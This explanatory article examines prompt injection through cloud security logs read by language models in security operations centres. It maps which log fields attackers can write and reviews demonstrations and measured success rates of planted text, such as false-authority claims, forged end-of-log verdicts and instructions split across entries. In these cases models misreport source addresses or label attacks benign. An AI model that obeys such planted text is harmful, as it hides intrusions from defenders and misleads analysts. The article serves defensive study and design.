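# Letting language models read cloud security data: isolation, least privilege and prompt injection through logs

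## What does it mean to let a language model read security data?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. It relies on telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about their own activity. Many SOCs now pass some of that telemetry to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. They ask the model to explain an alert, judge whether it matters or propose a response, and some let it carry out the response. This saves the team a lot of reading, but it also means that the model's output depends partly on text written by outsiders, including attackers.

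### From a web request to the analyst's screen

An online shop might run on Amazon Web Services (AWS) behind a web application firewall, which inspects each web request before it reaches the shop. A stranger sends a request containing a fragment of a database command, hoping that the shop's database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection. The firewall blocks the request and writes a record. According to AWS's *Log fields for protection pack (web ACL) traffic*, that record can include the time, the sender's network address and country, the page requested, the rule that matched and the action the firewall took. It can also include the request's headers, short labelled lines that the sender's software attaches. One header, the user agent, names that software. In a sample record that AWS publishes, the log keeps the text of two headers, a user agent naming a common command-line tool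 and another header containing the suspicious fragment.

The record then goes to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs, makes them searchable and raises alerts. Log sources rarely use the same format. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), one source uses "src_ip" where another uses "sourceAddress". The SIEM therefore has to split each record into fields, standardise the names and align the clocks. *Manage Cloud Logs for Effective Threat Hunting* (2024), from the US National Security Agency, adds an enrichment step, in which the SIEM attaches context such as user identities. These steps tidy the record's structure, but the wording inside a header mostly stays as the sender wrote it, though some systems cut long values short.

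Rules and queries now run over the stored records. For example, a rule can raise an alert when the firewall blocks forty requests from one address and then lets one through. That pattern may be worth investigating, though a single blocked request seldom is.

Software around the model takes the alert, fetches related log entries from the SIEM and builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the fetched entries. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes this as a common design, in which the software retrieves a batch of logs or alerts, places them in the model's context and asks for a classification, a summary or a recommended response. Microsoft calls supplying this context "grounding" in Security Copilot, its assistant for security teams. After the model answers, the product may fetch more data and run security and privacy checks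 before the analyst gets the result.

The analyst sees a few sentences, perhaps with a suggested next step, and a log of the intermediate steps. The model's prompt included the stranger's header, but whether the analyst sees it depends on what the model wrote and how much of the log the analyst reads.

### What the logs record, and why people cannot read them all

Firewall logs cover traffic that arrives from outside, while control-plane audit logs cover administrative actions taken through the control plane, the interface customers use to create, change and delete cloud resources. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says these logs help answer "who did what, where, and when?" AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* gives a sample record from CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. In it, a user named Paulo Santos starts the flow of events into a data store at 21:57 on 21 July 2023, two minutes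 after opening a session without multi-factor authentication. The record also includes his account number, network address, client software and the parameters of his request.

Identity logs record sign-ins and permission changes, both for people and for the accounts that software uses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* lists five sign-in logs for Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and advises organisations to collect every event in each. Application logs vary the most, because each application's developers choose what it records. The NSA warns that many applications handling critical information log few details and little security context.

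Gaps in log collection can hide an attacker's activity. In the SolarWinds intrusions, according to the NSA, Russian operators used particular cloud interfaces that kept their activity out of the conventional web-console logs. But complete collection is expensive. Google Cloud disables most of its Data Access logs, which record reads of customers' data, by default because they can grow very large.

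More data also means more alerts, many of them false. The Australian Cyber Security Centre observes that teams more often err by collecting too much data than too little, and that analysts overwhelmed by false positives may miss real incidents or respond late, which it calls alert fatigue. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), from the security training body SANS Institute, calculates that reading 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each takes 750 hours, or the full working day of about 94 analysts. A vendor of AI tools for SOCs sponsored that paper, and 4,500 is far from typical. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, also a vendor's survey, found a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000, raised by the largest organisations. But it also found that a thorough investigation took a median of about 45 minutes. At that rate, even 100 alerts would occupy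 nine or ten analysts all day, and 18% of the SOCs surveyed had fewer than five. No team investigates every alert in full, but a team of four would fall behind even with half that work.

Fixed rules are of limited use against this, since each one matches a pattern that somebody foresaw. Much of an investigation consists of finding the relevant record among scattered tools, inconsistent names and old tickets, and language models suit work that mixes procedure with prose. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 responses, found that 79% of SOCs use some AI or machine-learning tool, while 36% have built such tools into a defined workflow. The 79% includes older kinds of machine learning, so it is an upper limit on the share that use language models.

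### Reading, concluding and acting

Giving a language model access to security data can mean granting at least three powers, which a team can grant separately. The model *reads* when telemetry enters its prompt. It *concludes* when people or software treat its output as a judgement, especially in triage, which means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or needs an immediate response. It *acts* when its output changes a system, for example by blocking a network address or disabling an account.

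A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to look up data or take action. The model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, and the surrounding software runs the query or action and adds the result to the prompt. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. Microsoft put an MCP server for Sentinel, its SIEM, into public preview in autumn 2025. Petri's *Microsoft Sentinel and Security Copilot Gain New Agentic Features* describes the server's purpose as letting AI agents reach and reason over the security data in Sentinel.

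An analyst assistant reads data and reports to a person but cannot change systems. Security Copilot in its basic form is an example. It summarises incidents, explains suspicious scripts and turns plain-language questions into database queries, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent chooses and makes tool calls over several steps, and those calls may change systems. Vendors use the word more loosely, and Microsoft also applies it to simple prompt-and-response tools. Microsoft Perception, announced on 17 November 2026, is built from agents. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* lists one agent that assesses incoming alerts and another that investigates incidents, both generally available. Response playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but people must approve high-impact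 actions.

Automated response is older than language models. Many SOCs run a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which carries out playbooks that staff wrote in advance, such as one that quarantines a machine when a certain kind of event occurs. With an agent, the model picks the next step based on what it has just read.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models in network and IT operations, uses a finer scale with four levels. The lowest is a read-only assistant, followed by an analyst that uses query tools, a planner with limited power to make changes, and a controller that makes changes and checks the results in a continuous loop. The survey defines each level by which tools only read, which tools write, and which checks the system cannot bypass. Of the 13 operational systems it could classify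 from the literature up to August 2026, one was at the lowest level, seven at the second and five at the third. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. Companies do not publish everything they run, so the count reflects the published evidence more than what is in use.

Concluding is easy to overlook on such a ladder, because a model can reach a verdict without a write tool. The consequences depend on how the verdict is used. Microsoft's documentation for six early Security Copilot agents describes three that triage alerts or incidents and may resolve them based on their own analysis. Microsoft points out that none of the six takes irreversible actions, and that a person can easily reverse a status change. But someone first has to notice that the verdict was wrong, and an overworked analyst is less likely to look again at a resolved alert than at any other.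 Until someone does, the intruder can continue the attack.

### One stream of text

Databases have a good defence against the attack on the online shop. A programmer can send the database a query with an empty slot, and send the value for the slot separately. The database engine treats anything in the slot as a value and never runs it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent defence.

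A language model reads its prompt as a single sequence of tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and calculates which token is likely to come next given all the earlier ones. The developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the user agent from the blocked request are all tokens in that sequence. Developers mark the parts off from one another, and model companies train their models to give instructions priority over data. But the marks are also tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency. David C describes such measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not contain it.

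In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no access to the recruiter's system submits a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve it.

Injected text is easier still to deliver to a model in a SOC. An attacker who plants text in a document or on a web page has to wait for the victim to retrieve it, but a SOC logs hostile requests on purpose, and several of the logged fields contain text the sender chose. Pandey and Bhujang therefore assume a weak attacker who has no credentials or foothold in the network and can only send traffic to public services. This attacker knows that a model reads the logs somewhere downstream but doesn't know the exact wording of its prompt. The same request can carry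 both the intrusion and instructions for how the model should describe it. The model then has to distinguish evidence from instructions when both reach it as plain text.

David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. The argument is based on how present models work, and it is a strong reason to doubt any guarantee against prompt injection. But a model that can be manipulated in principle could still resist most attempts, and only experiments can show how often planted text succeeds.

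### The confused deputy

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

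A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone else. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and could not show which it was using to open a given file. Hardy proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", each of which identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and the user did not have one.

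A model in a SOC is a deputy of this kind. It may have permission to search a whole organisation's logs and close alerts, while the stranger at the start of this section could only send a web request. If the stranger's text steers the model, the stranger can act with the SOC's authority. This case is harder than Hardy's because a model combines everything it reads in one calculation, whereas his compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can reach any tool the model can. He also passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Much of the text in a SOC comes from anonymous strangers, so the rule, taken literally, would leave the model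 almost no permissions. How narrow they can be in practice is a question of least privilege, the principle of giving an identity only the permissions its task needs.

### What there is to protect

Prompt injection can lead a model to a wrong conclusion even when the model has no tools. A false "harmless" label or a summary that omits the intrusion can delay or prevent a response. Intruders have long tried to achieve the same result by deleting or disabling logs, and the NSA recommends strict controls on who may alter them. Those controls do not prevent prompt injection through logs, because an injected entry accurately records what the attacker sent and the damage happens when the model reads it.

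Secrecy matters because logs hold names, network addresses and sometimes credentials. According to Google Cloud, audit logs for its Firestore database include the authentication token of certain requests. A model that reads such logs can repeat their contents in an answer to the wrong person or in a tool call that sends data outside the organisation.

The safety of the systems themselves depends on what the model has the power to do. SOCs already automate tools that can quarantine machines, block traffic and revoke credentials, and any of these actions can halt a business if it hits the wrong target. In a warning about ordinary playbooks, which use no language model, the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt the service. If planted text can steer an agent, an attacker might be able to choose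 which service the agent disrupts.

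## Which parts of a log can an attacker write?

The record of the blocked request to the online shop contains information from both the cloud provider and the stranger who sent the request. The provider fills in the provider-derived fields, such as the time and the action the firewall took. Client-supplied fields, such as the user agent, contain whatever the sender put there. To reach a model through a log, an attacker needs a client-supplied field long enough to hold a sentence, and software that passes that field to the model.

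### One blocked request, field by field

The fictional record below follows the format of AWS's firewall log but omits some fields. The attacker has put a fragment of a database command in the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. The request's user agent contains a false message for whoever reads the log.

| Field | Value in the shop record | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
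| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | Provider-derived |
| Action | Block | Provider-derived |
| Rule that matched | shop-sql-injection | Provider-derived (the shop's staff named the rule) |
| Match details | SQL injection in the query string; matched text "10", "AND", "1" | Mixed |
| Client address | 203.0.113.24 | Provider-derived |
| Country | NL | Provider-derived |
| Request ID | req-7f3a91 | Provider-derived |
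| Method | GET | Client-supplied |
| Path | /products | Client-supplied |
| Query string | id=10 AND 1=1 | Client-supplied |
| Host header | shop.example.com | Client-supplied |
| X-Forwarded-For header | 198.51.100.7 | Client-supplied |
| User-Agent header | The name of a common browser, then a sentence presenting the request as a test that the security team approved | Client-supplied |

An attacker also has some influence over the provider-derived fields. Sending the request through a rented server in another country changes the recorded address and country, and the attacker can choose when to send it. But these fields have a fixed form, so the attacker can make them misleading but can't write a sentence in them. Among the client-supplied fields, the method is normally one short word, while the path, query string and user agent can all hold prose.

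A client can send an X-Forwarded-For header with any content. The header can be mistaken for something the network supplied, because proxies, which relay traffic on behalf of others, use it to pass on the original visitor's address. In the shop record, it names a machine that had nothing to do with the request.

An attacker can write part of the match details, because the firewall's finding repeats some of the request's text. In AWS's *Log examples for protection pack (web ACL) traffic*, the finding for one blocked request lists three pieces of its suspicious header. A developer who withheld the headers and gave the model only the finding would still pass on some of the attacker's words. The attacker has less room here than in a header, since AWS fills in these details only for rules against SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and the pieces in its samples are very short.

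The firewall log has no field for the request body, which carries the contents of a submitted form. However, one of the AWS samples concerns a suspicious body, and the finding includes the pieces that matched. Application logs may contain much more of the body, depending on what the developers chose to record.

### The same division in an audit log

Cloud storage access logs contain a similar mixture. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) connected an agent to a decoy storage bucket of fake files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. When someone accesses the bucket, CloudTrail records the requests and software groups them into sessions. The agent then gathers context and writes an incident report.

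The researchers reduce each CloudTrail event to nine fields. They class seven as provider-derived: the time, the source address, the access key, the acting identity, the bucket, the operation and any error code. The other two, the user agent and the object key (the name of a stored file), are client-supplied.

This division determines how the software groups events. It puts events in the same session if they share an address, access key, identity and bucket, and if consecutive events are no more than 15 minutes apart. If it grouped them by user agent instead, an attacker could change the user agent with every request and appear to be many unrelated visitors.

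An attacker can choose an object key without permission to store anything, because a request to read a file also has to name it. In principle, someone could request a nonexistent file whose name is a sentence. Fewer attackers can use this route than the one through the shop's website, because the decoy bucket refuses anonymous requests and the paper assumes an attacker with working credentials.

Client text can also appear outside these nine fields. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists other places, including request parameters of up to 100 KB and the host name that the client provided. CloudTrail cuts the user agent off at 1 KB, but that leaves room for roughly 170 words of English.

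Manivannan and Alharthi argue that client-supplied fields need further treatment before a model reads them, including length limits, escaping and a marked-off region of the prompt. They say their prototype does none of this. It respects the division when grouping events but still puts the object keys into the prompt for the report. They say this gap must be closed before any production deployment. The gap is more serious with a decoy, because an attacker who suspects that a resource is a decoy can write text there and expect a defender's software to read it.

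Their tests don't show how much the gap matters, because none of the ten staged incidents included planted instructions. The agent fully reconstructed nine of the ten, and the researchers could trace every factual claim in its reports to the evidence. But the researchers scored the reports themselves, and the paper's table of settings has placeholders where the names of the two models should be.

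### Names, usernames and error messages

Pandey and Bhujang also count DNS queries and attempted usernames among the fields an attacker can write. DNS, the domain name system, translates names such as shop.example.com into network addresses, and many organisations log the names their machines look up. The owner of a domain can invent any number of names under it. Malicious software inside the network can look up these names, and an outsider can sometimes cause a lookup, for instance by sending email from a domain that the receiving server checks. Each dot-separated part of a name can have at most 63 characters, so an attacker has to split up a longer message.

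Error messages are harder to classify because the organisation's own software writes them, but they can contain text from outsiders that a SOC should not trust. In the usual route, described in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a user enters something that the application cannot process, and the application logs an error that repeats the input. The attacker needs no cloud account for this. Attacker-written text can also arrive in a response from an outside service, or in the output of a malicious software package while the organisation builds its code.

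*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, first published in September 2025 by SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, starts by demonstrating two simple attacks. In one, the researcher planted text in the user agent of a web request, and then in the path. In the other, he planted it in the username of a failed login to a server through SSH, a common remote-login service. Both times, the model followed the planted instructions and gave a false source address in its summary.

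LevelBlue withheld the third case while it discussed the matter with a vendor, which it later named as Microsoft. Windows records a failed login as event 4625, which includes the username and domain that the client supplied. The documentation the researcher found limited usernames to 20 characters. He tried 30, and all of them appeared in the event. He then tried 120 in each of the two fields, and all of those appeared too.

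That was enough room for a two-part instruction. The researcher used the username to tell any model reading the log to give a different workstation name and source address in its summary, and the domain to tell it not to mention the change. He then gave the event to a model that he had told to act as a SOC assistant and summarise logs. In its summary, the model named a payroll workstation that had no part in the login, gave the false address and recommended that the analyst investigate that address. In LevelBlue's scenario, the analyst examines the payroll machine while the real attack continues elsewhere.

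LevelBlue published one response for each planted text and did not name the models, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. The event stayed accurate, so an analyst who opened it would have seen the real address close to the planted text. Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That is reasonable for Windows alone, because a log of failed logins should record what the client sent.

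### Why refusing a request does not keep its text out

The firewall blocked the stranger's request but still logged it. Similarly, a server that rejects a login logs the attempted username, because a run of these names helps analysts recognise somebody guessing passwords. A SOC that discarded the text of refused requests would lose much of the evidence it collects logs for.

Some software logs text from connections that are never fully established. According to PointGuard AI, a security vendor, the AI agent software OpenClaw logged two headers from connections that closed before the handshake finished. It didn't truncate or sanitize the headers, so an unauthenticated client could write long passages into a log that the agent might later read.

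Being blocked can even help the attacker. An ordinary page view may sit unread among millions of others, but blocked requests and failed logins tend to raise alerts, which SOCs hand to models. Ghostjacking, an attack presented at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, uses this. SC Media reports that in one version the attacker deliberately triggers a firewall block so that the request's user-agent string reaches an AI agent through the firewall's log.

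The attacker does not have to be connected when the model reads the text. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, call the technique passive prompt injection, because the planted text stays in storage until an analyst asks the model about those logs. They also split instructions across several log entries for the model to put together. Limiting the length of each field therefore protects less than it seems to, and a filter that inspects one entry at a time may find only harmless fragments.

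### Keys that let outsiders create whole events

Some monitoring services accept events directly from the browsers of a website's visitors. These include Sentry, which collects reports of software errors, and Datadog, which collects logs and performance data. The website's code needs a key to send events, and because the code runs on the visitor's machine, any visitor can find the key. Datadog therefore does not allow its ordinary keys in browser code and requires a separate client token. Sentry's equivalent is the Data Source Name (DSN), an address that contains a key.

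These keys can send data but cannot read it. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says they are safe to make public for that reason, but also that anyone can use one to send an organisation events "with any information they want". Sentry considers such abuse rare and lets customers block addresses or replace keys. Sentry's *My DSN key is publicly visible* tells customers that a visible key is not a vulnerability, because its holder cannot read, change or delete anything. Datadog also sees no risk of data loss from a visible token, but recommends replacing tokens regularly to prevent other misuse.

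This reasoning works well if the worst a false event can do is waste a developer's time. It is weaker once a model reads the events, because an attacker only needs to be able to write events to attempt prompt injection. Replacing the key helps little, since the website has to publish the new one to every visitor too.

Being able to write a whole event is also more useful to an attacker than being able to write a single field. In the shop record, the stranger's claim of an approved test sits beside a firewall finding that contradicts it. But someone with a public key can write a complete error report, including the description and technical details, so that everything in it supports the planted instruction. Researchers have used a fake Sentry report this way against a coding agent, in an attack they call Agentjacking.

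### Escaping protects the parser, not the reader

Attackers wrote misleading text into logs long before anyone gave logs to language models. Classical log injection targets the parser, which is the program that splits a log into records, or the person who reads the result. Many logs use one line per event. If a login service writes usernames to such a log without checking them, an attacker can submit a username that contains a line break followed by a well-formed entry for a successful login. The parser then produces two records, one of them for a login that never happened. Attackers can also hide entries from an administrator who views the file by inserting control characters, which some terminals interpret as commands to move the cursor or erase text.

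Careful formatting solves most of this. AWS's firewall logs use JSON, a format that puts quotation marks around each text value. The logging software escapes any quotation mark inside a value by putting a backslash before it, and writes a line break as a backslash and a letter, so the parser can find exactly where the value ends. In one of the AWS samples, a header listing browser versions is full of escaped quotation marks. The parser handles them correctly, and a person can still easily read "Google Chrome".

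Escaping does little against prompt injection because a model can still read the escaped text. A parser reacts to a small, known set of special characters, and escaping removes their effect. A sentence that presents a request as an approved test needs none of those characters, so a correct logging system records it unchanged as a valid value in a single field. The sentence doesn't need spaces either, since the text in LevelBlue's failed logins had underscores between the words.

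Escaping is still worth doing because without it an attacker could forge provider-derived fields or entire records, and even a system that trusted only provider-derived fields would accept forged data. But software often decodes a record and rewrites it as a plain list of names and values for the prompt, as Pandey and Bhujang did in their simplest set-up, and this can turn the escaped characters back into ordinary ones before the text reaches the model. One of their four classes of attack imitates the structure of a log, with a false end-of-log marker followed by a forged verdict. A JSON parser would treat all of it as part of the value, but a model infers from learned patterns where the value ends and may take the forged verdict for a real one.

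### Which fields survive the journey into the SIEM?

The SIEM could remove the problem by dropping or shortening client-supplied fields, but analysts need many of them. Public documentation suggests that much of the text gets through. Humio's *Parsers and Generated Fields*, which documents a log-management system, shows the path and query string from AWS's firewall log going into the standard fields "url.path" and "url.query". Microsoft has a table for the same log with columns for the query string and the headers. The stranger's planted sentence is in a header, so Microsoft's table would have a column for it.

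Standard field names make logs easier to search, but they don't record who supplied the content. Someone who knows web requests will recognise that "url.query" comes from the client, but software that builds a prompt from a hundred such fields needs a separate list of who supplies each one. Each new log source adds fields to that list.

Even when a log table has a column for a field, text that an attacker writes to that field may not arrive whole, and an agent may never retrieve it. In *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at DEF CON 34 in 2026, John Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tested whether text planted in each one reached and steered the agents that used the SIEM's data. This is closer to real conditions than pasting a log extract into a prompt, because real systems shorten, rename and discard fields along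 the way. The published abstract does not name the fields or give success rates, so a SOC cannot yet use it to decide which of its own fields to worry about most.

An attacker may need to write only one field to mislead a model. In *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster at the same conference, Microsoft researcher Wilson built a representative triage agent and altered one piece of evidence in each trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the agent's verdict, and the agent still gave a coherent explanation for the wrong verdict.

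## How often does planted text change what the model concludes?

A single successful demonstration doesn't show how often planted text works. Several researchers have run enough trials to measure this for systems that only read and report, where the damage is a wrong label, a misleading summary or bad advice. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from the wording of the planted text, but the task, the model, the amount of other data in the prompt and the form of answer the analyst asks for also matter.

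### Forty-eight tests of one small model

Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of planted text on three tasks with four levels of defence, for 48 combinations in total. Each combination used 200 logs, 120 of them malicious. The researchers generated the logs from templates for attacks such as SQL injection, credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords in bulk) and DNS tunnelling (smuggling data inside domain-name lookups). In each malicious log, they added planted text to one randomly chosen field that an attacker could write to. GPT-4o mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, then read the logs one at a time.

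A *direct override* tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. *False authority*, which the researchers call persona hijack, is text written as if by a SOC administrator or team lead who has already cleared the entry. *Forged structure* is a false end-of-log marker followed by a verdict. *Obfuscated text* is an instruction made to look like encoded data.

The model had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The attacker succeeded if the model labelled the log benign, or if it recommended doing nothing or not escalating. A summary counted as a success for the attacker if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or concluded that the activity was benign when the log showed otherwise.

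With no defence, the prompt listed the log's fields as plain names and values. The structured prompt put each field between tags and included a statement that the contents were untrusted data. The scrubbed prompt did the same and replaced suspicious phrases with a marker. Constrained output used the structured prompt without the scrubber and limited the answer to a fixed label or a prewritten sentence.

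The table gives the share of the 120 malicious logs on which false authority and forged structure succeeded.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Structured | Scrubbed | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
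| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct overrides never produced a benign label, and they corrupted at most 15% of summaries. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because the standard override phrase is a well-known target of safety training. Obfuscated text failed in all 12 of its combinations, but this is weak evidence about real encoding, because the planted text was a readable instruction with a prefix that made it look encoded.

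The published results include no run on the same malicious logs without planted text, so these failures serve as a rough control. GPT-4o mini did not label any of the logs with direct overrides or obfuscated text as benign, so it could evidently recognise the attacks in them. The 68% for false authority is therefore probably due to the planted claim and not to a general inability to recognise attacks. The control is only rough because a crude override may itself have made the model more likely to label a log malicious.

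### Why summaries are easier to corrupt than labels

Planted text can influence more choices when the model summarises a log than when it labels one. A label answers one narrow question with one of a few words, while a summary also requires the model to choose which evidence to include and how to express doubt. In one example, the log contained an obvious SQL injection attack followed by a forged end marker and verdict, and the model summarised it as routine traffic.

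Pandey and Bhujang also counted the summaries that contained an explicit benign label. For forged structure with no defence they found none, even though 96% of the summaries were corrupted. The true count is probably higher, because the SQL injection summary they print says that the entry had been classified as benign. Still, most of the damage was by omission or softened wording, so a monitoring tool that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed it.

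Part of the gap between 96% and 17% arises because failure was defined in three ways for a summary but only one for a label. Still, a summary that omits the attack misleads the analyst who reads it, however failure is defined, and many teams use the model mainly for summaries.

### What the defences achieved

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of planted text, the attacker's success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with the structured prompt, 13.2% with scrubbing and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages include direct overrides and obfuscated text, which rarely worked even with no defence. For false authority and forged structure alone, the averages are about 50%, 33%, 22% and 24%, in the same order. An attacker who knows which kinds work would therefore succeed roughly one time in four against scrubbing or constrained output, about twice the rate averaged over all kinds.

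Constrained output did slightly better than scrubbing overall, but only because it did better against direct overrides. It was no better than scrubbing against the two kinds of planted text that worked. Nobody tested scrubbing and constrained output together, so their combined effect is unknown.

In one case, false authority, the output constraint made things worse. The model labelled 15% of logs benign under the structured prompt and 33% once the researchers added the constraint. With 120 logs, sampling error is about seven to nine percentage points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the constraint comes too late, after the model has read the forged claim, and that being forced to choose then leads it to label more of the doubtful cases benign.

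Each combination included 80 harmless logs to reveal whether a defence labelled everything malicious. But the published tables cover only the malicious logs, so they don't show how many extra false alarms each defence would cause in a SOC.

### A simulator that predicted the wrong attack

Tests on live models cost money and can be hard to repeat, so researchers sometimes use a simulator instead. Pandey and Bhujang built one that decides each outcome by a fixed calculation, with success rates based on earlier prompt injection research. They compared its predictions with GPT-4o mini's results on all 48 combinations.

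The simulator predicted that direct overrides would get 92% of malicious logs labelled benign with no defence, but the measured rate was 0%. It was close for forged structure in undefended summaries, predicting 95% against a measured 96%, but it underestimated how well that attack would work against the defences. Its average error was 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was only 0.22 for labels and below 0.5 for the other two tasks.

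The simulator was wrong because it was based on research from a time when direct overrides worked well, and they no longer did on the model being tested. The GPT-4o mini results could mislead in the same way if applied to newer models, since GPT-4o mini was already old when the paper appeared in May 2026. A SOC that wants to know how its assistant behaves has to test that assistant, and test it again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

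The logs are another limitation. They used the field names of two public datasets, but their content came from templates and never passed through a working SIEM, which could have broken up a planted sentence or made it stand out more.

### Higher rates on production models

Karanjai and colleagues built a larger test called LogInject and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 (one in five) contain planted text. They tested three production models against attacks with four goals: hiding the attacker's activity, creating false alarms, extracting information, and taking over the model's output.

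With no added defences, the attacks in LogInject succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across the models, and up to 88.2%. That is well above the 50% that false authority and forged structure averaged on undefended GPT-4o mini, so the problem isn't confined to one small model. The two averages don't measure quite the same thing, though, because LogInject's combines four attack goals. These include raising a false alarm, which wastes an analyst's time, and concealing an intrusion, which gives the attacker longer to act.

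Splitting an instruction across several log entries, which the researchers call context stitching, succeeded 76.4% of the time. Whole instructions succeeded only somewhat more often, so attackers lose little by splitting them to get past filters that check one entry at a time.

The researchers then combined three defences: an input filter, a prompt with stronger warnings, and an output check. This cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%, which suggests that different kinds of defence work better together than any one of them did on GPT-4o mini. But 8.4% is roughly one attempt in twelve, and an attacker who sends web requests can easily make thousands of attempts. The rate also covers only the attacks tested, and someone who studied the defences first might succeed more often.

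### The planted text has to reach the model

The tests on GPT-4o mini gave the model one log at a time and always included the planted text. A deployed assistant usually searches a large store of logs and gives the model only the excerpts that best match the analyst's question, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. If the search leaves out the planted entry, the attack fails because the model never receives it.

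Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes an experiment that separates these two steps. The testers built a log summariser, hid an instruction in a user agent, and asked the summariser about failed logins and directory traversal (attempts to read files outside a website's own folders). In the published examples, a successful attack added an instruction to the summary for the analyst to contact an address belonging to the attacker.

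The tests used five small open models and a store of 10, 50 or 100 logs. The store contained either one planted log, several copies of it, or one planted log disguised with security terms that resembled the analyst's question. Each model ran 50 times in each of the nine conditions, for a total of 2,250 runs. The attack succeeded in 362 of them, or 16.1%.

| Logs in the store | One planted log | Repeated planted logs | Disguised planted log |
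|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

Almost none of these conditions had a success rate near the overall 16.1%. About nine in ten of the successes came from the stores with only 10 logs. In two of the conditions with a 0% rate, the search never retrieved the planted log, so those conditions didn't test whether the models would resist it. In the other two, the search retrieved it every time and the models still didn't follow it, perhaps because the surrounding logs made it less prominent.

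A SOC can't count on a large log store for protection, because analysts narrow their searches. Someone investigating a suspicious address may ask the model about ten entries from one evening, and the attacker may have written most of them. Small organisations may also have few logs to search and fewer people to check the model's answers.

With 10 logs, repeating the planted text lowered the success rate to 13.6%, from 60.4% for a single copy, even though the search retrieved the repeated text in every run. Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that the models treated the repeated lines as noise. With 50 logs, however, repetition was the only method that worked, and one model, Mistral 7B, accounted for most of the successes.

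The models also differed widely. Qwen 2.5 7B followed the instruction in every run with 10 logs and a single planted entry, whether or not the entry was disguised. It averaged 26.4% across all nine conditions, while Phi-3 Mini averaged 2.4%. A low rate can reflect a general weakness at following instructions rather than good security. All five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the prompt contained no warning about untrusted text, so the experiment's findings about retrieval are more useful than its absolute rates.

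### The form of the analyst's question

Forensic investigators have a similar problem when they use a model to examine a computer that an attacker already controls. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a Black Hat Asia 2026 talk, Nakajima tested a model connected through MCP to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from computers. This attacker must control the computer under investigation to plant the text, and is therefore stronger than one who can only send web requests.

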